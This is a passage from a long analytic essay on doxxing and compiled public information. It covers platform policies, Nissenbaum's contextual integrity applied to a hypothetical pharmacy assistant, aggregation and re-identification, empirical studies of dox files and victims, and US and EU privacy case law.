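Wikipedia comes closest to treating the compiling itself as the offence. As of April 2024, its harassment policy bans posting another editor's personal information unless that editor has voluntarily disclosed it on Wikipedia. Personal information includes real names, job titles, employers, workplace addresses, photographs and profiles on other sites. The ban applies even if the information is public elsewhere or wrong. An editor who attempts to "out" someone can be blocked immediately, unless the attempt was unintentional and without malice.

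The policy also protects editors who use their real names, whom anyone can look up. Their openness is "not an excuse" to post the results of "opposition research" about them, and it can be harassment to repeatedly challenge their edits by bringing up opinions they expressed elsewhere. Wikipedia's editors have also rejected the general idea that they should "investigate" one another.

Wikipedia can keep such a strict rule because it has another way to handle conflicts of interest, which are the best reason for investigating an editor. Suppose an editor secretly works for the company whose article she keeps improving. A colleague who finds her employer's staff page may not post it on Wikipedia, but may email it to an administrator or arbitrator, sending only the minimum necessary to as few people as possible. The evidence then reaches someone with the power to act without being shown to the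 crowd. Large social networks have no obvious equivalent, because the audience of a call-out usually wants an employer or the public to act, and a network's administrators have no authority to discipline a business such as a pharmacy.

The rule also suits a site where editors are supposed to judge one another's edits and can mostly do so without knowing who wrote them. Wikipedia could not apply it to the encyclopedia as a whole, because every biography compiles published facts about a person. Articles that comply with its separate policy on living people do not count as harassment.

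AgnesDeLion (2021), in *The publishing of personally identifiable information without the owner's consent*, quotes an even stricter rule from the social network Mastodon, against "aggregating, posting, and/or disseminating" a person's private, personal or demographic data without express permission. As worded, the rule covers gathering the data for any purpose, even if nobody posts it. It would be almost impossible to enforce against someone who gathers facts in a document on their own computer, since moderators can't see it.

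### Removing search results

Google Search does not host the viewer's list but may lead people to it. The assistant or an authorised representative can ask Google to remove results that show her address, phone number or email address. The request has to list each web address, and Google weighs it against the public interest.

Google's doxxing policy applies to a page with other personal information about her only if the page also contains explicit or implicit threats against her, or calls for others to harm or harass her. The viewer's list of five facts is personal information, so whether the policy applies depends on whether people have written such threats or calls around it.

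If Google agrees to a request, it removes the page either from all results or only from searches that include her name or another identifier, such as an alias. Even the narrower remedy makes compiling harder, because most people who want to build a file on someone start by searching for the name. But Google's *New options for removing your personally identifiable information from Search* rules out removing public records on government or official sites from results, so original sources such as the county register would be as easy to find as before.

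The table compares the rules. "Not listed" means the platform's rule doesn't name this kind of information, although a moderator might still act on it.

| Platform | Employer | Home address | Relatives | Items already public | Does intent matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube | Not listed | Yes, if "non-public" | Not listed | Exempt if widely available | No |
| Meta | Not listed | Yes | Not listed | Addresses covered; contact details exempt if the person published them | No, but context matters for partial addresses |
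| TikTok (2025 guidelines) | Not listed | Yes | Not listed | No exemption | For doxxing, not for addresses |
| GitHub | Not listed | Yes | Not listed | May be allowed | Yes, for public items |
| Discord | Probably | Yes | Probably | No exemption | Yes |
| Twitch | Work address, for doxxing elsewhere | Yes | Not listed | No exemption | Only for doxxing elsewhere |
| Medium (2018) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Covered | Yes |
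| Wikipedia's harassment policy | Yes | Yes | Not listed | Covered, unless the person disclosed them on Wikipedia | Mainly for the penalty |
| Google Search | Only alongside threats or calls to harass | Yes, on request | May make their own requests | Covered, except on official sites | Not for addresses |

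## Why might a compilation be wrong when every item in it is public?

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argues that people share information under the norms of a particular setting, such as a workplace or a doctor's surgery, and that moving it elsewhere can break those norms even if it was never secret. This theory, contextual integrity, is her answer to the argument used by platforms that exempt public information, which is that it seems odd to forbid the viewer to repeat facts about the pharmacy assistant that he was free to read. That argument is hard to answer, and in *Protecting Privacy in an Information Age* Nissenbaum (1998) called it the "knock-down" argument because it had such a hold on judges, companies and other philosophers.

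### Privacy in public

Nissenbaum's main example in 1998 was a CD-ROM for marketers that the software company Lotus and the credit bureau Equifax announced in April 1990. It was to contain the names, addresses, marital status, household income and likely purchases of about 120 million people in the United States. The companies cancelled it the following January, before it went on sale, after an estimated 30,000 letters of protest. Executives insisted that it would not have violated anyone's privacy, since they had used only information from the public domain and none of it was intimate.

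Nissenbaum thought the protesters had a real grievance but couldn't explain it with existing theories. Philosophers and lawyers had mostly written about keeping the government out of people's lives, or keeping everyone out of their intimate affairs. William Parent even thought it a "glaring paradox" to call information private once a newspaper or other public source had documented it.

She suspected these writers had overlooked the problem because it barely existed before computers. Hundreds of people may see a man jogging in Central Park, but he still has no alibi if none of them noticed him. Searching public records used to mean travelling to a courthouse and copying them out, which gave people a practical obscurity that nobody had needed to defend.

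She replies to the knock-down argument that people who let others see something have not agreed to every use of it. Shoppers accept that other shoppers can look into their trolleys, but they have not agreed that someone may record the contents, sell the record and use it to predict their behaviour. She distinguishes exposing something to view from giving up control over it. Patents and copyright already depend on this distinction. For example, an author can publish a book and still stop other people from printing it.

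Nissenbaum has to show that the norms protect something valuable, because if they were only habits, people would get used to new ones and the change wouldn't matter much. One answer, which she takes from James Rachels, is that people can have different kinds of relationship only if they can choose who knows what about them. Ferdinand Schoeman gives the example of a woman who is active in the gay pride movement in San Francisco but keeps her sexuality private from her family and colleagues in Sacramento. The streets of San Francisco are public, but she could still reasonably feel violated if somebody confronted her about it in Sacramento.

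### The five parameters

In 1998, Nissenbaum admitted that she had no ready theory of which norms belong to which settings. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (Nissenbaum, 2004) went further, building on the political philosopher Michael Walzer's idea that society has separate spheres, each with its own principles for distributing goods. It distinguished norms of appropriateness, which govern what information fits a setting, from norms of distribution, which govern who may pass it to whom. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)* (Zimmer, 2005) illustrates appropriateness with a patient, who may be expected to tell a doctor about his physical condition but not his salary.

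Nissenbaum set out a fuller version in her 2010 book *Privacy in Context*, from which Internet2, an American technology consortium for universities, has posted extracts. She analyses each passage of information from one party to another, which she calls a "flow". Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, gives a flow five parameters:

- The subject is the person the information is about.
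- The sender is whoever passes it on.
- The recipient is whoever gets it.
- The type of information is what it concerns, such as a diagnosis, a salary or an address.
- The transmission principle is the condition under which it passes, such as confidence, consent, legal duty, need or sale.

The transmission principle is the least familiar of these and has often puzzled readers. Nissenbaum explains it with a video camera in a public place. People in the street can normally see who is looking at them, but they can't see who is watching through the camera. This difference remains even though, as the camera's defenders point out, any passer-by could already see the people it films.

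Contextual integrity differs from theories that define privacy as control over one's own information, because consent is only one of its possible transmission principles. Tax officials require people to reveal their earnings, and voters expect to know how their representatives voted. Neither disclosure violates privacy on Nissenbaum's account, even if the subject would rather not share the information. So a doxxing target's lack of consent doesn't by itself show that a flow of information was inappropriate.

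### The test

*Privacy in Context* has a nine-step procedure for assessing a new practice, which comes down to four stages:

1. Describe the practice as a flow of information, filling in all the parameters.
2. Identify the setting and the norms already entrenched there. When somebody has moved information, the natural place to look is the setting it came from.
3. Note where the new flow departs from those norms. A change in the people involved, the type of information or the transmission principle is a "prima facie" violation, meaning that the practice is presumptively wrong.
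4. Judge whether the practice is morally better than what it replaces. If it is, the presumption fails and the practice is legitimate.

In her 2019 paper, Nissenbaum divides the last stage into three layers. An evaluator considers who gains and who loses, then ethical and political values such as autonomy and freedom of speech, and then the purposes of the setting. She thinks most debates about privacy neglect the purposes. For example, someone could weigh an employer's benefit from seeing job applicants' medical records against the applicants' embarrassment. But patients who feared such disclosure might lie to their doctors or stay away, which would defeat the purpose of medicine. She accepts that doctors break confidence to report certain diseases to health officials, because stopping the spread of disease is one of medicine's purposes.

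### Applying it to the pharmacy assistant

The table describes two of the five items, first in their original settings and then in the viewer's list.

| Parameter | Staff page: original | Staff page: in the list | Property register: original | Property register: in the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | The assistant, as an employee | The assistant, as a person accused of discrimination | The assistant, as a property owner | The assistant, as a person accused of discrimination |
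| Sender | Her manager | A stranger who watched the video | The county | A stranger who watched the video |
| Recipient | Customers, and anyone else who opens the page | The video's audience | Anyone who looks up the property or its owner | The video's audience |
| Type of information | The name and face of someone who works there | The name of the woman in the video | Who owns a house | Where the woman in the video lives |
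| Transmission principle | Her employer publishes it so that customers know who is serving them | The viewer posts it without her knowledge, beneath an accusation | The county records it under legal duty and shows it to people who search | The viewer posts it, unasked, beneath an accusation |

The sender and the transmission principle clearly change for both items. The subject is the same woman, but Nissenbaum describes people by the capacity in which they appear, and she no longer appears as an employee or an owner. Whether the type of information changes is more debatable. The address is worded the same in both places, but people use the register to answer questions about property, while angry strangers can use the list to find her. One change is enough for a prima facie violation, so the test doesn't depend on whether the type of information changes.

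The viewer might object that the recipients haven't changed, since both pages were open to everybody. Nissenbaum has encountered this defence, "public is public", in arguments about court records. She answers that we have to compare what actually happens to the information before and after. A few people with some interest in a property consult its entry, whereas thousands of people interested in a video saw the list.

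His search of the register is harder to fault than his post. The county lets anyone search by name, so when its website showed him the entry, the information flowed roughly as it was meant to. His purpose was unusual, but purpose is not one of the five parameters of contextual integrity, so under the theory the violation lies mostly in the publishing. Anupam Datta, who worked with Nissenbaum on formalising the theory, has urged her to add a parameter for use, and in 2019 she was increasingly persuaded. With that addition, gathering facts about a stranger for a call-out could be a violation even before anyone published them.

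The table is also of little use for judging a compilation, because each pair of columns describes a single item, much as a moderator would examine it. The viewer would have broken the register's norms even by posting the address alone. In 1998 Nissenbaum objected to profiles partly because they move information between settings, and partly because joined items reveal more than any of them does alone, which others now call the mosaic effect. In her 2019 paper she adds that information derived from other information needs norms of its own. People may let a fitness company know their weight and habits, but if the company infers heart disease from these, it should not assume that it may treat the inference as casually as the weight. Similarly, the fact that a property register and a class timetable are open doesn't establish that anyone may publish a guide to finding one particular woman.

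The last stage leads to different conclusions about the two items. A customer who used the staff page to complain to the employee's manager would be using it as intended. Naming her to thousands of strangers is harder to justify, though other customers have an interest in hearing about discrimination, and an employer who ignored a private complaint might respond to a public one. But the clip omits what led up to the refusal, and she can't easily answer thousands of people, so reasonable evaluators could disagree about whether naming her is justified.

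The address is much easier to judge. A property register lets buyers, lenders and tax officials establish who owns what. Posting her address under the video doesn't help them do that, and it doesn't help anyone decide whether she discriminated. The judgment might change if the customer had accused her of neglecting a house she rents out, because her ownership of it would then be part of the accusation.

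Contextual integrity therefore gives platforms a better reason for protecting addresses more strictly than names, as most already do. The same reasoning applies to the dance class and to her sister, whom nobody has accused of anything, but most platforms protect neither.

### Does it merely defend custom?

*Privacy in Context* concedes that a test that flags every departure from entrenched practice is "inherently conservative". People who expose wrongdoing in a new way therefore start with a presumption against them. This could be a serious defect, because norms of discretion can protect the wrongdoer as well as the innocent.

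Nissenbaum defends the presumption by arguing that entrenched norms usually represent a settled compromise among many interests, though a better practice can still displace them at the last stage. She expects critical theorists to call this naive and argue that many norms became entrenched because they suited the powerful. She replies only that she hopes a clear-eyed evaluation will expose such norms. This leaves the burden of proof on whoever wants to break an entrenched norm. In the pharmacy case, that may be a customer who did suffer discrimination.

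Custom can also shift toward less privacy. When a police officer in a helicopter spotted marijuana in a man's greenhouse, Justice Sandra Day O'Connor of the US Supreme Court reasoned that he could not expect privacy from a height at which the public regularly flew. By that reasoning, people lose a little privacy whenever a new way of watching them becomes common. In *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, Diamantis predicts that the same would happen if courts adopted Nissenbaum's theory. Companies would keep reissuing a disputed practice in modified forms, and any version that survived in court would eventually become part of the social background against which judges assess the next one.

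For example, the county register's searchable website is already a prima facie violation when compared with paper deeds in a county office, but the viewer's post is a smaller departure if the website is the baseline. Commercial people-search sites make the problem worse, because the viewer can argue that strangers have been able to buy home addresses for years and that this is now normal.

Nissenbaum can answer that only legitimate norms count, and that selling people's addresses to strangers was never legitimate, however common it became. She is probably right. But then the evaluator has to judge a norm before relying on it, so the verdict depends more on the evaluator's values and less on the norms than it first appears.

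### Whose description of the setting?

An evaluator has to say what the setting is to find its norms, and the parties may not agree. Diamantis gives the example of Google Search, which Nissenbaum compares to a library and its users to researchers. Google might instead describe users as consumers of its services, or as a product it offers to advertisers. Advertisers and the owners of the websites in the results would have their own descriptions. Diamantis worries that all of these are accurate in a sense and that the theory provides no way to choose between them.

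The pharmacy case has the same problem. The assistant would say that the viewer took information from her workplace and her home, while the customer would say that the setting is a public argument about discrimination, where people normally name those they criticise.

The values are no easier to pin down. Nissenbaum's list includes freedom, democracy, efficiency and security, and Diamantis complains that she never ranks them. He suggests that her theory may have no clear-cut violations, since even reading someone's secret diary might serve security. He also quotes James Rule, who thought it unreasonable to expect conscientious analysts to reach the same conclusion from the same facts.

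Nissenbaum gives the best reply in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online* (2011). She rejects treating the internet as mainly a commercial place and calls for norms specific to each setting. Someone who banks online is still banking, so the norms of banking apply. On this approach, someone evaluating the pharmacy list can largely ignore what kind of place X is, because the staff page and the property register have reasonably clear purposes, and the customer's description of the setting doesn't change what the register is for.

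This works less well for information that began online. If the viewer had also reposted a joke that the assistant made to a few dozen followers ten years ago, it would be hard to name an older practice whose norms governed it. Prégent (2025), in *Why you Should not use CI to Evaluate Socially Disruptive Technology*, goes further and argues that contextual integrity cannot assess technologies that severely disrupt a setting's own norms and values. Nissenbaum had already relaxed the test in 2019, allowing an evaluator to skip the comparison with an older practice and go straight from the five parameters to interests, values and purposes. But these are the considerations people dispute most, and they won't help much if a technology has changed a setting's purposes.

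Diamantis writes mainly about lawsuits, in which he expects rich companies to exploit every uncertainty against individuals. His prediction about who would win doesn't apply here, because the viewer and the assistant are both private people. But the uncertainty remains, and a moderator with a minute for each post could hardly carry out the full analysis. The analysis is more useful to the people who write platform rules, who can decide in advance that home addresses almost never belong under an accusation.

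Lisa Austin raised a more basic doubt in 2003, arguing that many norms about using information are better described in terms of more specific wrongs, such as harassment and defamation, which a general theory of norms may blur together. If the viewer had urged people to torment the assistant, "harassment" would describe it better than "a change of transmission principle". But he posted true facts without comment, so he neither defamed her nor clearly harassed her. Contextual integrity can explain why she might still have a complaint against him. It is less clear whether she has one if nobody ever calls, writes or turns up. Nissenbaum's test flags the post either way, and a sceptic could fairly ask what the assistant has lost.

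### Settings that expect scrutiny

Some people accept scrutiny as part of a role, and contextual integrity allows for this. Voters can expect to see a politician's voting record and clients can expect to see a lawyer's credentials, so someone who compiles a senator's votes is following the norms of politics. The difficult cases involve ordinary people whose conduct others consider a public matter.

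In *Free Speech and Doxing*, a podcast by the American law professors Eugene Volokh and Jane Bambauer, Volokh describes a boycott of white-owned shops in 1960s Mississippi. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, posted watchers outside the shops to write down the names of black customers who ignored the boycott. Organisers read the names aloud at meetings in churches and handed out printed copies. There were a few criminal attacks on people who hadn't complied. The lists contained only names, but Volokh guesses that in such a small community everybody knew where everybody else lived. In 1982 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the organisers' speech was protected.

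Nissenbaum's trolley example implies that listing the shoppers was a prima facie violation. They had let passers-by see them, but had not agreed to let anybody keep a record and read it out in church. An evaluator could still justify the lists at the last stage, because the boycott opposed racial injustice and its organisers had few other means of pressure. A shop owner at the time would have followed the same procedure and reached the opposite conclusion.

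Jane Bambauer, Volokh's co-host, describes doxxing and accountability campaigns as two sides of one coin, and observes that people tend to choose between the terms according to whether they mind the pressure. Contextual integrity can't prevent this, but it can make people explain their choice in more detail. Someone who defends the boycott lists has to say which norm the watchers broke and what purpose justified breaking it, and should then accept the same reasoning from a campaign they dislike.

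The pharmacy assistant is more of a public figure than a shopper but less of one than a senator. She serves the public, so other customers can legitimately ask about a refusal to serve someone. It is much harder to justify extending that scrutiny to her home or her Tuesday class.

### A right to stop people repeating true facts

Volokh (2000), in *Freedom of Speech and Information Privacy*, argues that a right to control information about oneself is "a right to have the government stop you from speaking about me". He says he would quite like to have such a right, but he reluctantly opposes it because of the precedent it would set. If protecting people's dignity is a good enough reason to suppress true statements, others could use the same reason to defend campus speech codes. A public that accepts laws requiring "fair information practices" may also become more sympathetic to laws requiring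 fair news reporting.

Volokh is particularly wary of "context-sensitive balancing", which he says judges have long used to justify a wide range of restrictions on speech. The last stage of Nissenbaum's test looks a lot like this. His answer to her comparison with copyright is that intellectual property law generally doesn't let anyone stop other people from communicating facts. Copyright protects an author's wording, but the assistant wants to stop people from sharing the fact of where she lives.

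Volokh makes an exception for promises. He is happy for the law to enforce the confidentiality that a lawyer or doctor implicitly promises, but he doubts that people expect the same of someone who sells them groceries. This exception allows for one of Nissenbaum's transmission principles, confidence, at least where the recipient has agreed to it. It doesn't help the assistant, because the viewer never promised her anything.

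Her best reply is that Volokh is writing about what the government may forbid. People have a legal right to say many things they shouldn't say, and a platform can refuse to host a post that no court could punish. Contextual integrity also requires an evaluator to weigh freedom of speech among other values.

This reply has limits. Nissenbaum's *Privacy in Context* proposes a general right to contextual integrity, from which legislators could derive rules for each sector. Volokh's objection would apply to those rules if they covered private speakers. Private rules can also harm speech, as journalists found when extremists used Twitter's 2021 rule to target protest footage.

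How much a rule limits speech also depends on which item it covers. A rule against naming the assistant would make it hard to criticise her at all, and a rule against mentioning her employer would make it hard to ask the pharmacy to act. The customer could make his whole accusation without mentioning her home address, her sister or her dance class.

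## How does joining public items raise the danger, and what is the evidence of harm?

Even someone who rejects contextual integrity could think the viewer's list is dangerous. It saves hostile strangers the trouble of searching, can reveal things that none of the original pages do, and gives strangers several ways to act on their anger. Researchers have good evidence that doxxing hurts people, but they know much less about how much of the harm comes from joining public facts together.

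### The cost of searching

Before the call-out, anyone could have looked up the pharmacy assistant's address in the county register, but hardly anyone had a reason to. This gave her practical obscurity, the protection people have while public facts about them are scattered and hard to find. The phrase usually refers to paper records, and the US Supreme Court relied on the idea in 1989 in a case about compiled criminal records.

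Hartzog and Stutzman (2013), in *The Case for Online Obscurity*, adapted the idea to the web. They call information obscure if it lacks at least one of four things that help people discover or understand it:

- Search visibility: a search engine can find it.
- Unprotected access: no password or privacy setting stands in the way.
- Identification: something links it to a particular person.
- Clarity: an outsider can understand what it means.

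Obscurity is therefore a matter of degree. The customer's clip was easy to find and open, but it didn't identify the woman. The register entry did, but people could perhaps find it only through the county website's own search box, and Hartzog and Stutzman treat that as quite different from appearing in Google's results. The viewer removed both obstacles for everyone else by posting his list under the clip.

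His search took an evening. Most people who are briefly angry about a video wouldn't search that long, but some of them might use an address that was already on their screen. The list therefore matters most for these people. A determined stalker would probably have found the address anyway, so a compilation could lead to many more letters and visits without making a visit from the most dangerous person much more likely.

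Several legal scholars think that practical obscurity has disappeared online, because search engines do instantly what used to take a skilled investigator. Hartzog and Stutzman disagree, citing estimates that general search engines missed 80–99% of the web. But doxxers can also pay someone else to search. In 2017, Snyder, Doerfler and colleagues reported in *Fifteen Minutes of Unwanted Fame* that dox-for-hire services would compile a file for as little as $5. As searching becomes easier and cheaper, a ready-made list adds less to what any angry viewer could get alone.

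Another critic, Heidi Reamer Anderson, accepts that people may lose obscurity but considers this loss small compared with the benefits of transparency. She may be right about records of misconduct, but the public benefit of knowing when the assistant teaches dancing is less clear.

### What the pieces reveal together

Joining facts can also produce new ones. *A Taxonomy of Privacy*, a page from the British digital rights organisation Open Rights Group, quotes the legal scholar Daniel Solove on aggregation. He writes that a single piece of information is not very telling, but in combination "bits and pieces of data begin to form a portrait of a person".

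Solove worries particularly about companies and government agencies that judge people by their files. He argues that these files distort people as well as expose them, because records usually show what someone did but not why. In a database, the arrest of a peaceful protester can look just like the arrest of a vandal. The pharmacy list has a similar fault, because a reader learns where the assistant lives and works but not why she refused to serve the customer.

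The mosaic effect is a narrower idea because the joined items must reveal something new. The term comes from American intelligence work, where analysts warned that outsiders could work out a secret from unclassified fragments. In the pharmacy list, the register shows which house the assistant owns and the timetable shows when she teaches, so someone who reads both can guess when she will be away from home. If the sister's birthday photograph is dated, it also shows roughly when the assistant was born.

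This argument is easy to abuse, since almost any fact might reveal something new when combined with others. A sensible check is to ask exactly what the combination reveals. The house and the dance class together reveal something specific. The employer and the sister together may reveal nothing new, because a reader who has both knows two things about the assistant and can't infer a third.

Often the most important thing a combination reveals is a person's identity. Suppose the pharmacy had no staff page. The clip shows the uniform of a chain that employs 120 people in a town of 60,000 adults. The assistant is evidently in her thirties, like one in five of the town's adults, and a commenter mentions that she lives in a neighbourhood where one in twenty of the town's adults live.

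| Clue | Adults who fit this clue alone | Adults who fit every clue so far |
|---|---|---|
| Lives in the town | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Works for the chain | 120 | 120 |
| Is in her thirties | 12,000 | 24 |
| Lives in the neighbourhood | 3,000 | 1.2 |

The commonest of these clues fits 12,000 people, and even the employer leaves 120. All three together fit only about one adult in 50,000.

The final figure is the average number of matches we would expect if we knew nothing else about the town, but we already know that the assistant matches. We should expect about 1.2 more among the chain's other 119 employees, so there is roughly a 30% chance that she is the only match. Otherwise the crowd has to choose between two or more people, perhaps by comparing photographs, and may pick someone who was never in the video.

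The calculation also assumes that the clues are independent, meaning that the chain's staff have the same mix of ages as the whole town and that staff in their thirties are as likely as anyone else to live in the neighbourhood. Either assumption may be wrong. If the branch is in that neighbourhood and a quarter of the staff live nearby, we should expect about six other matches instead of one, because where she works is already a clue to where she lives. If the neighbourhood is too expensive for most shop workers, she may well be the only match.

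### Ways to put pressure on someone

An angry stranger who has only a person's name can't do much except search. Each further detail, such as the person's employer, address or relatives, makes a different kind of pressure possible.

Someone who knows where the assistant works can ask the pharmacy to dismiss her. When Zhan and colleagues asked interviewees in mainland China about the consequences of doxxing, one woman said that rumours about her had reached her clients, that a few of her projects were suspended and that her mentor suggested she take a break.

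An address lets people visit the target, send things or call the police to the target's home. Another participant described deliveries of funeral wreaths, knives and joss paper, which people burn as an offering to the dead. In "swatting", a caller reports an invented emergency, such as a hostage-taking, so that armed police go to the home. Snyder and colleagues planned a watchlist of addresses from dox files so that police could check the list before sending a team.

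Relatives can be easier to reach than the target and may be less able to hide. A business rival exposed the contact details of one participant's parents, who ran their own business. Strangers kept phoning to harass the parents, who had to answer because any call might have been from a customer.

Most of these actions need only one item. A false police call requires an address but no information about the target's sister, so the address is dangerous even without the rest of the list. The full list adds to the danger because a target who deals with one kind of pressure is still exposed to the others. The pharmacy assistant could ask her manager to ignore complaints from people who had never visited the pharmacy, but that wouldn't stop people from harassing her sister.

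Information about the person's employer is different, because its danger depends on joining it to other information. The pharmacy can't easily discipline someone over a video unless it knows which employee the video shows. A stranger who connects the face, the name and the branch can make a complaint that the manager has to take seriously.

### What researchers found in dox files

Snyder and colleagues made the first large-scale measurement of doxxing. For about thirteen weeks in 2016 and early 2017, they collected about 1.7 million text files from Pastebin, a site for sharing text, and from the message boards 4chan and 8chan. They trained a program to recognise doxes from examples they had checked or taken from dox-for-hire services. It flagged 5,530 files, about 0.3% of the total. In tests, roughly a fifth of the files it flagged were not doxes, so the count is approximate.

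The researchers labelled 464 randomly selected doxes by hand. They found an address in about 90% of them, a phone number in 61%, information about family members in 51% and a school in 10%. The address figure may be too high, since a note elsewhere in the paper lists only 300 files with an address, which would be about 65%. They reported no figure for employers, although angry audiences often complain to an employer first.

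They also didn't record which items were already public. About 9% of the files contained passwords, which presumably weren't public, but nobody can tell from the published figures how many files contained only public facts. The targets were not much like the pharmacy assistant either. Their average age was about 22, 82% were male, and the most common group the researchers could identify was people who played video games.

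The doxxers' motives are closer to those behind a call-out. The researchers could infer a motive in 132 of the files they labelled. In about half of these (68), the motive was "justice", meaning that the target had supposedly wronged someone other than the doxxer, for example by scamming people on a forum. Another 52 were revenge for something done to the doxxer, and five were political.

Snyder and colleagues measured the effects by repeatedly checking the social media accounts mentioned in the files. In the first period, 17% of 87 Instagram accounts became more private or were closed, compared with 0.1% of 13,392 randomly selected accounts. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the random sample probably included abandoned accounts whose settings would never change. Attackers may also have taken over some of the doxxed accounts. Still, such a large gap is hard to explain unless the doxxing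 had some effect, particularly as about a third of the moves towards privacy across all networks came within a day of the dox.

Instagram introduced tools to filter abusive comments in September 2016, between the two collection periods. In the second period, only 6% of 141 doxxed accounts became more private. On Facebook, which had changed how it ranked posts, the share fell from 22% to 3%. The researchers credit these changes with protecting people, but they compared different targets at different times of year, so something else may have contributed.

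Instagram's filters reduced the abuse that the targets saw, but anyone could still read the dox files on Pastebin. If they are right, then, much of the harm that drove people to lock their accounts would have come from what the audience did, and the file would have mattered because it directed the audience to the targets. But changing a privacy setting is a crude sign of harm, because it doesn't reflect a call to someone's employer or a stranger at the door.

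### What targets report

Chen, Chan and Cheung surveyed 2,120 pupils for *Doxing Victimization and Emotional Problems among Secondary School Students in Hong Kong* (2018). They asked whether anyone had ever disclosed the pupils' personal information without consent, and measured depression, anxiety and stress with a standard questionnaire. About 31% said someone had shared their photos or videos, 30% their name, 15% their mobile number and 3.5% their home address.

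These figures are high because the question was broad. A classmate posting an unwanted birthday photograph would count. Pupils most often named classmates as responsible, and only 4% named strangers. The survey therefore mostly measured something milder than the doxxing that follows a call-out.

Almost every type of disclosure was weakly correlated with worse emotional health. The strongest correlations, for mobile numbers, were between 0.13 and 0.15, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The survey can't show whether the disclosure or the poorer emotional health came first. Unhappy pupils may have been easier targets, or more likely to remember being targeted.

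Disclosing the name of a pupil's school, which is hardly a secret, had correlations of about 0.11 with emotional problems, slightly higher than those for a home address. This is some evidence that disclosing a fact can hurt even if it isn't secret, but it is weak, because a pupil whose classmates shared her school's name may well have had other things shared too. Chen and colleagues analysed each type of information separately, so they couldn't say whether a name and a phone number together did more harm than either alone.

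A much larger survey is even less informative about compiling. Incogni (2026), a company that charges to remove people's data from the web, and the National Organization for Women, an advocacy group, surveyed adult women in the United States in January 2026. The survey defined doxxing as the public release of "private information", so a woman whose attackers had compiled only public records might reasonably have answered that nobody had doxxed her.

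In Incogni's *Survey* of 10,000 women, 27% had experienced online harassment, 79% agreed that people use personal information found online to target others, and only 17% had tried to remove such information. The 79% figure measures what respondents believe about harassers, and Incogni has a commercial interest in that belief.

The interviews by Zhan and colleagues come closest to answering this question. Participants described insomnia, panic attacks and constant watchfulness, and one man had suicidal thoughts and needed medication for stress-related heart symptoms. Some of the information about them was already public or semi-public. They said the harm came when doxxers combined these fragments, took them out of their original context and sent them to hostile people.

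Old posts are the clearest example. Participants did not consider the reappearance of an old post doxxing in itself, but it hurt them when doxxers combined it with new contact or identity information. This let a hostile audience connect a forgotten remark to someone they could now find. One woman compared the experience to strangers showing around pages of her diary.

This evidence from people who had been doxxed supports the view that joining public items matters. But the joining, the change of setting and the exposure to a hostile audience happened together, so participants could hardly have known how much each contributed. The researchers also selected only people whose identifying information someone had disclosed, with no comparison group of people who had faced similar anger without being doxxed.

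### Compiling, publicising and accusing

The accusation can do harm by itself. The assistant's manager would recognise her in the customer's clip and might dismiss her even if nobody posted anything else about her. Some of her neighbours might recognise her too. The viewer who made the list would not be to blame for any of this.

Publicising adds to the harm by giving the audience a way to reach her, and a single address posted under the clip would be enough to do that. The harm of compiling is any further harm that comes from combining that address with the other items on the list.

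Gathering information about someone can also get them killed, even if nobody publishes it or calls them out. Liam Youens paid the company Docusearch to find out where Amy Boyer worked, then went there and killed her. But her death doesn't show that joining public facts is dangerous, because a Docusearch subcontractor got the workplace address by lying to Boyer on the phone.

None of these studies isolates the harm of compiling. That would require comparing people who faced similar accusations and audiences, some with their details in one post and others with the same details scattered across many. Snyder and colleagues had some of the data needed, since their dox files varied in content and they tracked the accounts afterwards, but they didn't report whether fuller files led more people to lock their accounts.

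The researchers treated joining public facts as potentially harmful. They could have learned more about the targets by checking the dox files against other public sources, but refused because this would have meant "continuing the work of the doxers". That was a reasonable precaution, though their data can't show how much harm it prevented.

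## Does the law treat a compilation of public facts as a wrong?

Courts in the United States and Europe have accepted that a compiled record can invade someone's privacy even when every item in it was public. Legislators have mostly not addressed compiling. Doxxing laws usually cover public facts, but they punish publishing them with a hostile purpose or in a threatening way, and publishing a single address can be enough to break them. The viewer who posted the pharmacy assistant's details without comment would therefore be hard to convict in many places, and the US Constitution makes it difficult for American legislators to pass broader laws.

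### The FBI's rap sheets

The leading American case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *U.S. Dept. of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989). The FBI kept "rap sheets", summaries of arrests, charges and convictions, on more than 24 million people. A CBS correspondent and a press-freedom group used the Freedom of Information Act to request the records of four members of the Medico family, whose company Pennsylvania's crime commission had described as a legitimate business dominated by organised crime figures. The FBI released information about three of the Medicos after they died, but not about the fourth, Charles. The journalists wanted only the parts of his rap sheet that were already public record, and argued that he had almost no privacy interest in them.

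The Court disagreed, seeing a "vast difference" between records that someone might find by searching courthouses and police stations across the country and a computerised summary in one place. If the summary's contents had been freely available, nobody would have needed to ask the FBI for it. All but three states restricted access to criminal-history summaries, even though the individual events in them were on public record. The Court also pointed out that people forget information that was once public. In an earlier case, the Air Force Academy had posted summaries of cadets' disciplinary hearings on 40 noticeboards, and the Court still recognised that a former cadet could be harmed if old colleagues identified him years later.

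This is probably the clearest judicial statement that a compilation can be worse than its parts. But the case was about what the government must hand over, and the Court noted that whether someone could sue for invasion of privacy was a separate question. The only public interest the Court counted was in learning what the government is up to. Medico's record revealed little about that, and a journalist's interest in Medico himself did not count.

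In *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press*, all nine justices agreed on the result, but two did not join the main opinion, which exempted private citizens' rap sheets as a category. According to Vile (2009), Justice Harry Blackmun was reluctant to rule out weighing individual cases, and gave the example of a congressional candidate convicted of tax fraud.

The argument also depends on how hard the information is to gather. The FBI needed federal money and the cooperation of police forces across the country, whereas the viewer needed one evening. The list is therefore much closer to what the Court called freely available, although the assistant could still argue that hardly anyone would have spent an evening compiling it.

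### A search for someone's name

The European Court of Justice's *Google Spain and Google* (2014) concerned information that anyone could find in seconds. When people searched Google for Mario Costeja González, the results included old notices from the newspaper La Vanguardia about an auction of his property to recover social security debts. According to EU Law Radar's *Case C-131/12, Google Spain*, he unsuccessfully asked the newspaper to stop showing them. He also complained about Google, and Spain's data protection agency upheld that complaint. Google argued that it only indexed what others had published and did not control it.

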